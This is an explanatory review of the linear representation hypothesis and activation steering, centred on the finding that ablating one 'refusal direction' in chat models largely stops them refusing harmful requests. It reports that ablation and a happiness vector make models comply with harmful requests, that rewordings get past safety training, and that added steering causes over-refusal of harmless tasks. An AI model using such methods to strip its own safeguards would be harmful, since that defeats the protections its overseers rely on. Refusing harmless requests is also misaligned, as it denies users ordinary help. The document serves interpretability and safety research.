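# The refusal direction as evidence for linear representations in language models

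## What it means to represent a concept as a direction

A large language model turns text into lists of numbers, transforms those lists through many layers of arithmetic, and uses the last of them to predict the next word. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that high-level concepts, such as whether a text is in French or whether the person in it is female, correspond to directions in the space of those lists. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counted 16 papers that used the phrase by the end of 2023 and 612 by December 2025.

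In 2024 Arditi and co-authors found that removing a single direction from a chat model's internal activity largely stops the model from refusing harmful requests. Whether this shows that the model represents refusal as a direction depends on what "represent as a direction" means, and researchers have used the phrase in several senses.

### Activations, directions and projections

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector, or list of numbers, for every token, called the token's activation at that layer. Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. In LLaMA-2 7B, a Meta model with seven billion parameters, these vectors have 4,096 entries. Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, 4,096 numbers fix a point in a space of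 4,096 dimensions.

A direction is a line through that space, specified by a vector of length one. We can find how far an activation extends along a direction by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, which gives their dot product. For example, the dot product of an activation h = (5, 5) and a direction u = (0.6, 0.8) is 3 + 4 = 7, so the part of h that lies along u, its projection, is 7u = (4.2, 5.6). Subtracting the projection from h leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with u is zero. Two vectors with a dot product of zero are orthogonal, or at right angles. For vectors of length one, the dot product is also the cosine of the angle between them, so papers report "cosine similarity" to measure how alike two directions are.

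A researcher can read from a direction by taking a dot product, or write to it by adding a multiple of the vector or subtracting the projection. Nothing so far guarantees that the concept read from a direction is the same one that writing to it changes.

### Subspace, measurement and intervention

Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separated three claims that often travel under the one name:

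- **Subspace:** the step from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the step from "man" to "woman", and to every other step between words that differ only in gender.
- **Measurement:** a linear probe, which is a linear classifier that reads a property from activations, can recover the concept.
- **Intervention:** adding a suitable vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

Their account starts at the model's output. Write λ(x) for the final vector that the model computes from a context x, such as "Long live the". The model also holds a fixed vector γ(y) for each word y in its vocabulary, the word's unembedding vector. It scores each word by the dot product of the two, and a function called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

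P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

A concept W, here male⇒female, is something that can vary while the rest stays fixed. Words such as "king" and "queen" that differ only in W form a counterfactual pair. By Definition 2.1, a vector γ_W is the *unembedding representation* of W if every such pair differs by a positive multiple of it:

γ("queen") − γ("king") = α γ_W, with α > 0

The multiple α may vary from pair to pair, but the direction may not. This is the subspace sense in exact form, and measurement follows from it in one line. When one divides the probability of "queen" by that of "king", the softmax's normalising constant cancels, which leaves

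log [P("queen" | x) / P("king" | x)] = λ(x) · (γ("queen") − γ("king")) = α λ(x) · γ_W

By Theorem 2.2, γ_W works as a linear probe on the context. It has one advantage over a probe fitted to data. If French texts were mostly about men, a fitted probe for gender could rely partly on whether the text is French, whereas γ_W comes only from pairs in which the language stays the same.

Intervention needs a vector of the other kind, one that lives among contexts. Here the definition depends on which concepts can vary freely of each other, a relation that Park and colleagues call causal separability. Gender and English⇒French are causally separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" fill all four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because no word is the French and the Russian version at once. Now take two contexts, "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch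 of England,", with final vectors λ₀ and λ₁. Definition 2.3 concerns pairs like this, where the second context makes W = 1 (female) more likely and changes nothing about any causally separable concept Z:

P(W = 1 | λ₁) / P(W = 1 | λ₀) > 1 and P(W, Z | λ₁) / P(W, Z | λ₀) = P(W | λ₁) / P(W | λ₀)

If λ₁ − λ₀ is a positive multiple of one vector λ_W for all such pairs, then λ_W is the *embedding representation* of W. It follows that λ_W · γ_W > 0 and λ_W · γ_Z = 0, which implies Theorem 2.5. For example, when c times λ_W is added to a context embedding, the log-odds of "queen" over "king" rise steadily with c, while the log-odds of "roi" over "king" do not change.

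A concept therefore has two vectors, one for reading and one for writing. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) reaches the same distinction from a different starting point. In its example, the vectors that write "cat" and "happy" into an activation are at an acute angle, but both concepts remain perfectly readable because the probe for each is orthogonal to the vector that writes the other.

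### Why angles need a justified choice

Training does not fix the angle between two concept vectors, so that angle is an unreliable way to compare them. Suppose we replace each word vector γ with Aγ and each context vector λ with A⁻ᵀλ, where A is any invertible matrix and A⁻ᵀ is its inverse transpose. Every dot product between a context vector and a word vector stays the same, so every probability does too, and training depends on the vectors only through those probabilities. But the angles between word vectors can change a great deal. For example, if gender points along (1, 0) and language along (0, 1), a matrix that keeps the first vector fixed and sends the second to (1, 1) changes the angle between them from 90 to 45 degrees without changing the model's outputs.

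An inner product is a rule that assigns lengths and angles to vectors, as the ordinary dot product does. Park and colleagues propose using a *causal inner product*, under which causally separable concepts are orthogonal. This rule unifies the two vectors for a concept, because taking the causal inner product with γ_W is the same operation as taking the ordinary dot product with λ_W (Theorem 3.2). A single representation of the concept therefore serves for the subspace, for measurement and for intervention.

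To find such a rule in practice, they assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept carries almost no information about a causally separable one. Learning that a random word is French says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This assumption narrows the candidates to a family, and from the family they pick the simplest member:

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

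Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which records how much they vary in each direction and how those variations correlate. Using its inverse discounts the directions in which words vary widely. The inverse also gives a formula for steering vectors, λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ_W, which needs only word pairs. Park and colleagues admit they have no principle for preferring this member of the family over the others.

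### The tests on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested whether real models contain such vectors, using 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, among them verb endings, plurals, gender, country⇒capital and four language pairs. Each concept had between 4 and 63 word pairs. For every pair, they computed the concept's direction from the *other* pairs, measured how far the left-out pair's difference extended along it, and compared the results with those for 100,000 random word pairs. The counterfactual pairs lined up far better than the random ones for 26 of the concepts. The exception was thing⇒part, with pairs such as "bus" and "seats", plausibly because seats relate to a bus rather differently from how other parts relate to their wholes.

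The causal inner product was close to zero for most pairs of the 27 concept vectors. The exceptions mostly made sense. Verb concepts overlapped with one another, as did language pairs, and capitalisation overlapped with language pairs that included German, which capitalises all nouns. The ordinary dot product gave fairly similar results in LLaMA-2. In Gemma-2B, a smaller Google model, the causal inner product still captured meaning, but the dot product did not.

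In the measurement test, the French⇒Spanish direction, built from single words, separated French from Spanish passages of Wikipedia, while the gender direction did not. In the intervention test, adding growing multiples of the male⇒female vector to the model's representation of "Long live the" changed the most likely next word from "king" to "Queen" and then "queen". At a multiple of 0.3, "king" was no longer in the top five. With "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the top word became "woman", with "queen" second, as one would expect if the vector represents femaleness and not queens in particular.

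The main empirical finding is that the word differences line up. Given that alignment, the intervention result is less surprising. The scores at this point in the model are dot products by construction, so adding the matching vector has to raise the score of "queen" relative to that of "king".

### Does the orthogonality mean anything?

The heatmap is more open to doubt, though its critics first addressed a follow-up paper. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the formal account to features without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal". It predicts, for instance, that the vector for "animal" is orthogonal to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal". In *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, posted on the forum LessWrong, Golechha and Nandi (2024) reran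 the follow-up's code on emotion words and on categories of unrelated words. They found the same orthogonality in both, even between sadness and joy, which one might expect to point in opposite directions.

Their explanation is that random vectors in high dimensions are usually nearly orthogonal. The dot product of two random unit vectors in n dimensions has mean zero and variance 1/n, so with LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions its typical magnitude is about 1/64. The causal inner product may strengthen this effect, because inverting the covariance spreads the word vectors out as evenly as possible. A longer version, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, calls the orthogonality results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

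One of the follow-up's authors replied under the post that the critics had never estimated a vector for joy in their plot. With both vectors estimated, the cosine between sadness and joy was 0.22, and the cosine between sadness and the difference of the two was 0.68, well away from a right angle. The author also added baselines with shuffled word vectors. The predicted orthogonality still appeared in the shuffled data, but only because the words for "mammal" were also among the words for "animal". When the researchers estimated the two vectors from separate words, the orthogonality disappeared in the shuffled data and remained in the real data. The critics welcomed the new controls but still worried about steering, because a scheme in which joy is not the opposite of sadness has no single line along which to push a model from one to the other.

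Lee and colleagues largely agree with the critics. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) argues that the hierarchical geometry is real, but that it can arise from how often words appear near one another and does not require exactly orthogonal concepts. The many near-zero entries in the LLaMA-2 heatmap are therefore weak evidence, since chance would produce most of them. The blocks of related concepts are better evidence. The objection does not apply to the parallel word differences, which were compared with a random baseline from the start.

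### From the output to the middle layers

All of this theory concerns the last step of the computation, where a context vector is combined with the word vectors. Park and colleagues say that they do not address the activations of intermediate layers. Yet Lee and colleagues point out that experimenters tend to find the clearest linear separation and the most effective steering in the middle of a network, and nobody has fully explained why. At any layer, adding a positive multiple of a vector v to an activation necessarily raises the reading along v, but only an experiment can show whether the later layers, which are not linear, turn that change into the right behaviour. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) begins to extend the work on hierarchies to intermediate layers, and to names such as "Babe Ruth" that span several tokens.

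Garg and colleagues give a formal account of the middle layers, in which features can again be written linearly without being readable by a linear probe. They suppose that an activation is a sum of feature vectors, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present, and that at most k of m possible features are present at once. The number of dimensions needed to recover the features grows roughly as k log(m/k) if any decoder is allowed, but roughly as k² if the decoder must be a linear probe. Either way, a model can store far more features than it has dimensions, which is known as superposition.

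### Some concepts or all of them

The linear representation hypothesis has a weak version, that some concepts (in practice, many) are directions, and a strong version, that all of them are. Lee and colleagues take the distinction from a 2024 essay by Lewis Smith. The weak version is hard to refute because its defender can always say that a counterexample was not one of the concepts in question. Even a failed probe may only mean that the researcher picked the wrong concept. For example, in a model trained on the board game Othello, which Nanda and co-authors studied, linear probes for "black" and "white" pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%.

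*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) gives a well-known counterexample to the strong version. It calls a feature with more than one dimension irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into statistically independent parts, as latitude and longitude might be, or into parts that are never active together, like breeds of dog. The paper searches for such features by grouping similar dictionary vectors from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months each appeared in order around a circle. This takes two dimensions, because a single line would put Sunday and Monday at opposite ends even though they are consecutive days.

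The circle also affects the models' answers. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. Engels and colleagues moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole layer from a prompt about the other day. They accept that the circle is "linear" in the sense that it lies in a flat, two-dimensional subspace, but they reject the claim that one dimension is always enough to represent a concept.

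Two papers from 2026 limit what we can conclude from the circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B stores months in a circle but does not use the circle to add. When asked which month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from questions about months into ordinary addition problems, the model gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases (counting answers exactly 100 too high as correct) and never gave a month. This fits the earlier interventions, which changed the day named in the question and not the addition.

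Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether points between the days on the circle mean anything. Engels and colleagues had seen "very late on Monday" shift towards Tuesday. In Llama-3.1-8B, clock times shifted a day's activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it about as much as clock times did. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, whereas a push of the same size off the circle, along the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours. When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, the activation mostly moved from one day towards the centre of the circle rather than around it.

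On this evidence, each weekday seems to have roughly its own direction, with distance from the centre representing confidence. This partly supports the hypothesis, but not its strong form. Seven directions in one plane cannot vary independently, so a researcher who found one and showed that it controlled the model's answers would still have only part of how the model represents the week.

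## Four earlier experiments in steering models with vectors

Between June and December 2023, four papers introduced methods of activation steering, which changes a language model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it runs. All four experiments intervened inside the network, where the theory of Park and colleagues does not apply, so they directly test whether moving the activations along one direction produces the intended behaviour.

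### Shifting attention heads towards truth

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) was motivated by a gap between what a probe can read from a model and what the model answers. The paper tested Meta's LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Linear probes distinguished true answers from false ones about 40 percentage points more accurately than the model answered the questions.

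The probes read the outputs of attention heads, the components of a layer that gather information from other tokens and add the result to the residual stream. Probes on many heads did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3% accuracy. Li and colleagues chose the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and, for every new token, added this vector to each head's output:

α σ θ

Here θ is the head's truthful direction, σ is the standard deviation of its activations along that direction, and α sets the strength. Multiplying by σ makes the shift proportional to how much the activations normally vary.

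The main score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, so a model cannot score well by replying "I have no comment" to everything. For Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, the score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. Prediction of ordinary web text became somewhat worse (the loss rose from 2.56 to 2.92), and stronger steering produced more replies of "I have no comment". Using only 5% of the questions, the method raised LLaMA-7B's score from 30.5% to 43.5%, less than the 49.5% the model reached when its prompt included example answers. The directions transferred slightly to MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where accuracy rose from 35.7% to 40.2% without retuning.

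The most useful result for the linear representation hypothesis is a comparison of ways to choose θ. Steering along the difference-in-means vector, which is the average activation on true answers minus the average on false ones, raised the score from 30.5% to 42.3%. The probe's own direction raised it only to 34.8%, and a random direction gave 31.2%. The experiment therefore tests both the measurement and the intervention sense of linearity, and the best vector for detecting true answers was not the best for steering. Li and colleagues also trained a second probe, constrained to be orthogonal to the first, and it too beat chance. They concluded that truth occupies a subspace and not just one direction.

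### A vector from one pair of prompts

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) used a method called activation addition. It runs the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracts one set of activations from the other at a chosen layer. It then adds a multiple of the difference to the residual stream at the start of the user's prompt. The method needs no probes or labelled data. Given the prompt "I hate you because", GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter OpenAI model from 2019, produced an insult without steering and a declaration of love with it.

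A vector made from "weddings" and a blank prompt raised the share of GPT-2-XL's completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90% at the best layer. The vector also improved the model's predictions of sentences from wedding-related web pages, left its predictions of unrelated sentences about as good as before, and barely changed its answers to factual questions. These checks matter because a vector for a concept, in the intervention sense, should not affect other concepts.

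Later revisions of the paper added newer models, with more modest results. In LLaMA-3-8B, the share of negative film reviews that the model continued in a positive tone rose from 41.7% to 66.9%. But a measure of disfluency also rose, from 6.1 to 15.2, and the continuations strayed further from the reviews. Turner and colleagues also say they tried various prompt pairs until they found ones that worked, and they list some that failed.

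Activation addition tests only the intervention sense. A single pair gives a single difference, so it cannot show whether other pairs would give parallel differences. Turner and colleagues nevertheless drew the strong conclusion that their success demonstrates that models "use" feature-related information. They pointed out that adding numbers to roughly chosen places in memory would produce nonsense in most computer programs.

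### Reading and controlling honesty and harmfulness

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, combined reading and steering for many concepts, including honesty, power-seeking and emotion. They typically collected activations for pairs of contrasting prompts, took the difference within each pair, and found the direction along which those differences varied most (their first principal component), which they called a reading vector. For honesty, each pair contained the same statement, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be dishonest. The vector distinguished new examples of the two kinds of prompt with over 90% accuracy.

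Adding a fixed honesty vector at several layers raised the multiple-choice accuracy of LLaMA-2-Chat 13B on TruthfulQA from 35.9% to 42.4%. A second method, which recomputed the vector for every question from a truthful and an untruthful version of the prompt, raised it to 54.0%, a gain nearly three times as large. Part of that advantage may come from information about the particular question, but the result gives little support to the idea that a single direction captures all of honesty.

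The experiment on harmfulness is the most relevant to refusal. Zou and colleagues built a reading vector from 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions in Vicuna-13B, a chat model based on LLaMA, and it classified over 90% of new instructions correctly. They then reworded the harmful instructions in ways known to get past the model's safety training. Accuracy stayed above 90%, even with a rewording that led the model to refuse only 16% of harmful instructions. Information about harmfulness was still present when the model complied, so harmfulness and refusal must be at least partly separate. A vector built by contrasting harmful with harmless instructions could therefore represent harmfulness, refusal or both.

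Adding the harmfulness vector raised that 16% to 81%, but the share of harmless requests that the model followed fell from 98% to 92%. This drop is over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. A conditional version, which pushed each activation further towards whichever side it was already on, reached 83% on harmful requests with the same drop on harmless ones.

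### Averaging over hundreds of questions

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, replaced the single prompt pair with between 290 and 1,000 pairs per behaviour. Each pair contains the same multiple-choice question twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once by the other letter. One question, for instance, asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. The steering vector is the difference-in-means vector at the answer letter:

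v = average over all questions of [a(question, matching letter) − a(question, other letter)]

Here a is the activation at the chosen layer. Because only the letter differs, much of what is specific to each question cancels out. Panickssery and colleagues added v to the residual stream at every token after the user's prompt in the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat.

They tested seven behaviours on 50 new questions each. For corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction, the 7B model's average probability of the answer matching the behaviour was 0.64 normally, 0.91 with the vector added and 0.20 with it subtracted. Adding the sycophancy vector instead lowered the probability from 0.69 to 0.62, but when the model answered in its own words, the same vector raised GPT-4's rating of its sycophancy from 0.58 to 1.26 out of 10.

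The refusal vector showed the reverse pattern, with a clear effect in multiple choice but none measurable in free text. It came from 408 questions, each with a refusing and a non-refusing answer. In multiple choice, subtracting the vector lowered the 7B model's probability of the refusing answer from 0.74 to 0.42, and adding it raised the probability to 0.89. In free text, the refusal ratings were 4.60 with the vector subtracted, 4.62 without steering and 4.62 with it added. A possible explanation is that the model's activations at an answer letter record which option is the refusal, which may differ from what leads it to start writing a refusal. In free text, the vector's similarity to the model's activations was still high on phrases such as "I cannot help". But since steering with the vector had no measurable effect on written answers, there is little evidence that the model uses it to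 refuse.

Contrastive activation addition mainly tests the intervention sense. Averaging the activation differences improves the vector but hides whether the subspace sense holds, because a mean difference exists whether or not the individual differences are parallel. The method also adds the same vector for every prompt. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) objects that this ignores how much of the behaviour is already present, so the same multiplier can leave two prompts at different levels of refusal.

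The four experiments compare as follows:

| Experiment | Source of the vector | Where it is added | A main result | Sense of linearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference-time intervention (Li and colleagues) | Mean difference between true and false answers | Outputs of 48 attention heads | Alpaca's true and informative score: 32.5% → 65.1% | Measurement, intervention |
| Activation addition (Turner and colleagues) | One pair of prompts | Residual stream, start of the prompt | GPT-2-XL completions about weddings: 2% → over 90% | Intervention |
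| Representation engineering (Zou and colleagues) | Main direction of variation among paired differences | Activations at several layers | LLaMA-2-Chat 13B on TruthfulQA: 35.9% → 42.4% | Measurement, intervention |
| Contrastive activation addition (Panickssery and colleagues) | Mean difference over hundreds of question pairs | Residual stream, every token after the prompt | Llama 2 Chat 7B, refusing answer: 0.74 → 0.89; no change in free text | Intervention, some measurement |

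### What successful addition leaves open

When adding a vector changes behaviour, we learn how the later layers respond to that vector, but not whether the model relies on it without steering. For example, Zou and colleagues raised the rate at which LLaMA-2-Chat 13B complied with harmful requests from 0% to 100% by adding a vector for happiness. This is probably because cheerful text and refusals rarely go together, so a strong push towards one makes the other less likely, and not because the model represents compliance as happiness.

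To separate these possibilities, they also used pairs of scenarios, one more desirable than the other, to find directions for "utility" in several ways. They tested each direction by using it to read the concept, steering the model's text with it, and removing it from the activations. A standard linear probe read utility most accurately, but adding or subtracting its direction changed the text little or not at all. A direction taken from contrasting prompts did well at both reading and steering, but removing it caused no noticeable drop in the model's accuracy, so a vector can steer a model without being necessary for that accuracy. The difference-in-means vector did best across the three tests.

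*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that steering identifies a "control handle", and that more evidence is needed to claim that the model represents the concept, meaning that the direction is a variable in the model's own computation. This evidence could include effects that carry over to new kinds of prompt and stay specific to the concept. One of the paper's examples is the claim that a model "has a refusal variable".

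One reason for caution is that steering vectors can be much larger than the changes that occur naturally in a model's activations, as they were in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026). The paper tested vectors meant to make a model perform simple word tasks, and compared them with other vectors of equal length. In a Llama model, the vector for the task had an effect of 0.824 on a normalised scale, while four others ranged from −0.316 to 0.085. In a Qwen model, the vector for the task scored 0.544, but three vectors built for comparison scored between 0.612 and 0.665. A random vector scored 0.175, so length alone was not enough to produce effects that large. When the researchers kept the task the same but swapped the output labels, the unsteered models followed the new labels and the steering effect did not. That is what one would expect if the vector pushed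 the models towards particular output words rather than towards performing the task.

Another difficulty is that quite different vectors can have the same effect. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed vectors from the same questions in seven prompt formats. The vectors steered about equally well, but the cosine similarity between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports that vectors trained to act at a single layer were nearly orthogonal to those trained to act at all layers together, and argues that this is expected because vectors trained together can split the steering between layers.

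Such results do not rule out a single underlying direction. Suppose the later layers respond only to the first coordinate of an activation. Then adding (1, 3, 0) has exactly the same effect as adding (1, 0, 3), though the cosine similarity of the two vectors is only 1/10. Both vectors act only through their component along the first coordinate axis, and neither is close to that axis.

Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, argue more generally for linearity, on the grounds that vector arithmetic on activations would not work well if features such as sentiment were not at least roughly linear. This is reasonable, and it supports the weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts are directions, but it does not show that any given steering vector is the model's own representation. The natural next step in testing that is to remove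 a direction as well as add it, which is why Arditi and co-authors, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), paired addition with directional ablation.

### How well steering has held up

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the largest early comparison of methods, had discouraging results. It tested detection and steering for 500 concepts in two sizes of Google's Gemma-2. For steering, a language model rated each response on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The combined score ran from 0 to 2 and was 0 if any of the three ratings was 0. Detection scores ran up to 1, with 0.5 for guessing.

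| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction, trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Zou and colleagues' reading method | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The probe and the difference-in-means vector detected concepts equally well, but the difference-in-means vector steered more than twice as well, much as Li and colleagues had found for truthfulness. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 on detection, so good detection is weaker evidence for linear representation than it seems. The poor steering scores are also only weak evidence against linear representation, because much of the shortfall comes from how researchers find the vector. ReFT-r1 also uses one direction per concept, and it scored more than twice as high as difference in means because it was trained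 to steer well.

Newer comparisons support the same conclusion. Sparse autoencoders had scored only 0.165 for steering in AxBench, but Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found in *Steering LLMs?* that these autoencoders came close to LoRA, a compute-efficient form of fine-tuning, when their features were selected and labelled with a better procedure. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) evaluated 23 methods on two models and found that steering methods that learn their intervention tend to balance effect and side effects better than those that don't.

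Average scores can hide how often steering backfires. Braun and colleagues applied contrastive activation addition to 36 sets of questions in Llama 2 7B Chat. For about a third of the questions, the vector made the desired answer less likely relative to the alternative. The proportion ranged from 3% for some behaviours to 50% for others. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) had already found that success depended more on the behaviour than on the model.

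They traced the variation to the individual differences that are averaged to make the vector. Steering tended to work well for behaviours whose differences pointed in similar directions, and poorly for those whose differences scattered. This in effect tests the subspace sense in the middle of a network, much as parallel word differences test it at the output. It is better evidence for linear representation than successful steering alone, because it links the vector's effect to a structure that existed before anyone intervened.

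It is less clear that the link holds in general. Braun and colleagues also found that steering worked better where the two sets of activations were well separated along the vector, and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports similar correlations across several model families. But *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) examined 50 behaviours, including personality traits and impersonations of public figures, and found that measures of separation did not predict success. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) tried to steer models towards correct reasoning. Choosing the attention heads with the best separation worked no better than choosing heads at random, and reversing the vector made no consistent difference. The difference in activations between right and wrong reasoning may only reflect how hard the problem is, in which case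 steering along it would not help the model solve the problem.

Vectors that work in one setting may also fail in another. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors, and their effects dropped significantly when the models had to summarise text or write emails. Combining up to four vectors weakened the intended traits and made the text less coherent.

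*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. The side effects were widespread but predictable, and often asymmetric. For example, steering towards behaviour A might strengthen B, while steering towards B weakened A. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest linear picture, in which each behaviour has one vector and the effect of A on B depends on their dot product. Both the dot product and the causal inner product are the same in either order, so the two side effects should have the same sign. Explaining the asymmetry requires either separate vectors for reading and writing each behaviour or a contribution from the non-linear layers in between.

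## The refusal experiment and what it tests

To test whether models rely on a direction when they refuse, Arditi and co-authors tried both adding and removing that direction in 13 open chat models. The models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

### Design

For each model, they recorded activations on 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones, such as a request to describe two benefits of going to college. They took the activations from the tokens between the user's instruction and the reply, where the model has processed the whole request and is about to answer. The difference-in-means vector is

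r = (average activation on harmful instructions) − (average activation on harmless instructions)

Each combination of layer and token gives a different candidate for r. Arditi and co-authors kept the candidate that controlled refusal best on a separate set of prompts while changing little else. The vector is called the refusal direction because they chose it for its effect on refusal.

They used r in two interventions on an activation x, where r̂ is r rescaled to length one:

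Addition: x′ = x + r

Directional ablation: x′ = x − r̂(r̂ · x)

Addition shifts the activations at one layer by a fixed amount. Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along r̂ at every layer and token, so no later layer can restore it.

### Sufficiency and necessity

If adding r makes a model refuse a harmless request, then r is sufficient for refusal. If ablating r̂ stops the model from refusing a harmful request, then r̂ is necessary. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains why neither result implies the other. If a model refuses whenever at least one of two signals is present, adding either signal causes a refusal, but removing one has no effect while the other remains. If the model refuses only when both signals are present, removing either one prevents refusal, but adding one alone does not cause it.

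The steering experiments of 2023 mostly tested whether adding a vector was enough to produce a behavior, so each vector could have been one of several triggers, or a trigger that never occurs naturally. A successful ablation is evidence against both possibilities, at least for the prompts tested. A failed ablation would have been harder to interpret because, as Heimersheim and Nanda note, networks sometimes contain backup components that take over when a researcher disables the usual ones.

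Ablation can also mislead, because enough damage to a model will stop it from doing almost anything, including refusing. The evidence that the direction is necessary for refusal is therefore only as good as the evidence that the rest of the model still works. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses both interventions more cautiously, only to test the "representational relevance" of a direction and not to establish that it causes refusal.

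### Results

Arditi and co-authors tested ablation on 100 new harmful instructions. Their refusal score is the share of replies that contain a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". In Llama-3 8B, ablation reduced this score from 0.95 to 0.01. The share of replies that a separate harm classifier rated safe fell from 97% to 15%. The two measures can differ because a reply without a stock phrase may still be harmless. For instance, when asked for proof that the Earth is flat, an ablated Llama-3 70B offered to help but then explained that no such proof exists.

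Adding r instead made models refuse ordinary requests. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous, and it called a list of present continuous verbs "illegal and unethical".

One possible concern about these results is that Arditi and co-authors chose r partly for its effect on refusal. A smaller replication in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) avoided this by choosing the direction that best separated refused harmful prompts from answered harmless ones. Ablating it in Llama-3.1-8B reduced refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, and the model still answered every harmless request. The effect was weaker than in the original experiment, though the prompts and the model also differed.

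The ablated models otherwise performed much as before. On tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, Arditi and co-authors found an average drop of less than one percentage point, and most changes were too small to distinguish from noise. The largest exception was Qwen 7B, whose score on school mathematics problems fell from 48.1% to 41.8%.

Ablating r lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Many of its questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes or misinformation, and answering them truthfully often requires rejecting the premise. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama-3 8B denied that it does, while the ablated model suggested possible motives. Either r represents something broader than refusal, or models reject false premises and refuse requests partly through the same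 mechanism.

After ablation, Llama-3 8B could still write a refusal, although it no longer responded to harmful requests with one. Arditi and co-authors tested this by asking the ablated model to repeat a standard refusal sentence, which it did. The main result therefore can't be explained by ablation just preventing the model from producing the words of a refusal.

### Why removing a direction differs from subtracting a vector

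Subtracting r from the activations also prevents refusal, and in Llama-3 8B it brought the refusal score down to the same 0.01. The two methods differ in what they do to harmless prompts. Suppose that activations have only two entries, and that the average is (4, 1) on harmful instructions and (0, 1) on harmless ones. Then r = (4, 0) and r̂ = (1, 0), and the interventions have these effects:

| Starting activation | After ablating r̂ | After subtracting r |
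|---|---|---|
| Harmful average (4, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Harmless average (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (−4, 1) |

Ablation and subtraction both move the average activation for harmful prompts to the average for harmless prompts. But ablation leaves the harmless average unchanged, while subtraction moves it to a region where the model's activations do not normally lie.

Real models show the same contrast. Arditi and co-authors measured how well Llama-3 8B predicted its own replies to harmless instructions. The loss was 0.195 for the untouched model, 0.213 with r̂ ablated and 0.441 with r subtracted. These losses correspond to a geometric mean probability of about 82%, 81% and 64% for the actual next token. Subtraction raised the loss more than ablation did in all 13 models.

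### When the harmless average is not at zero

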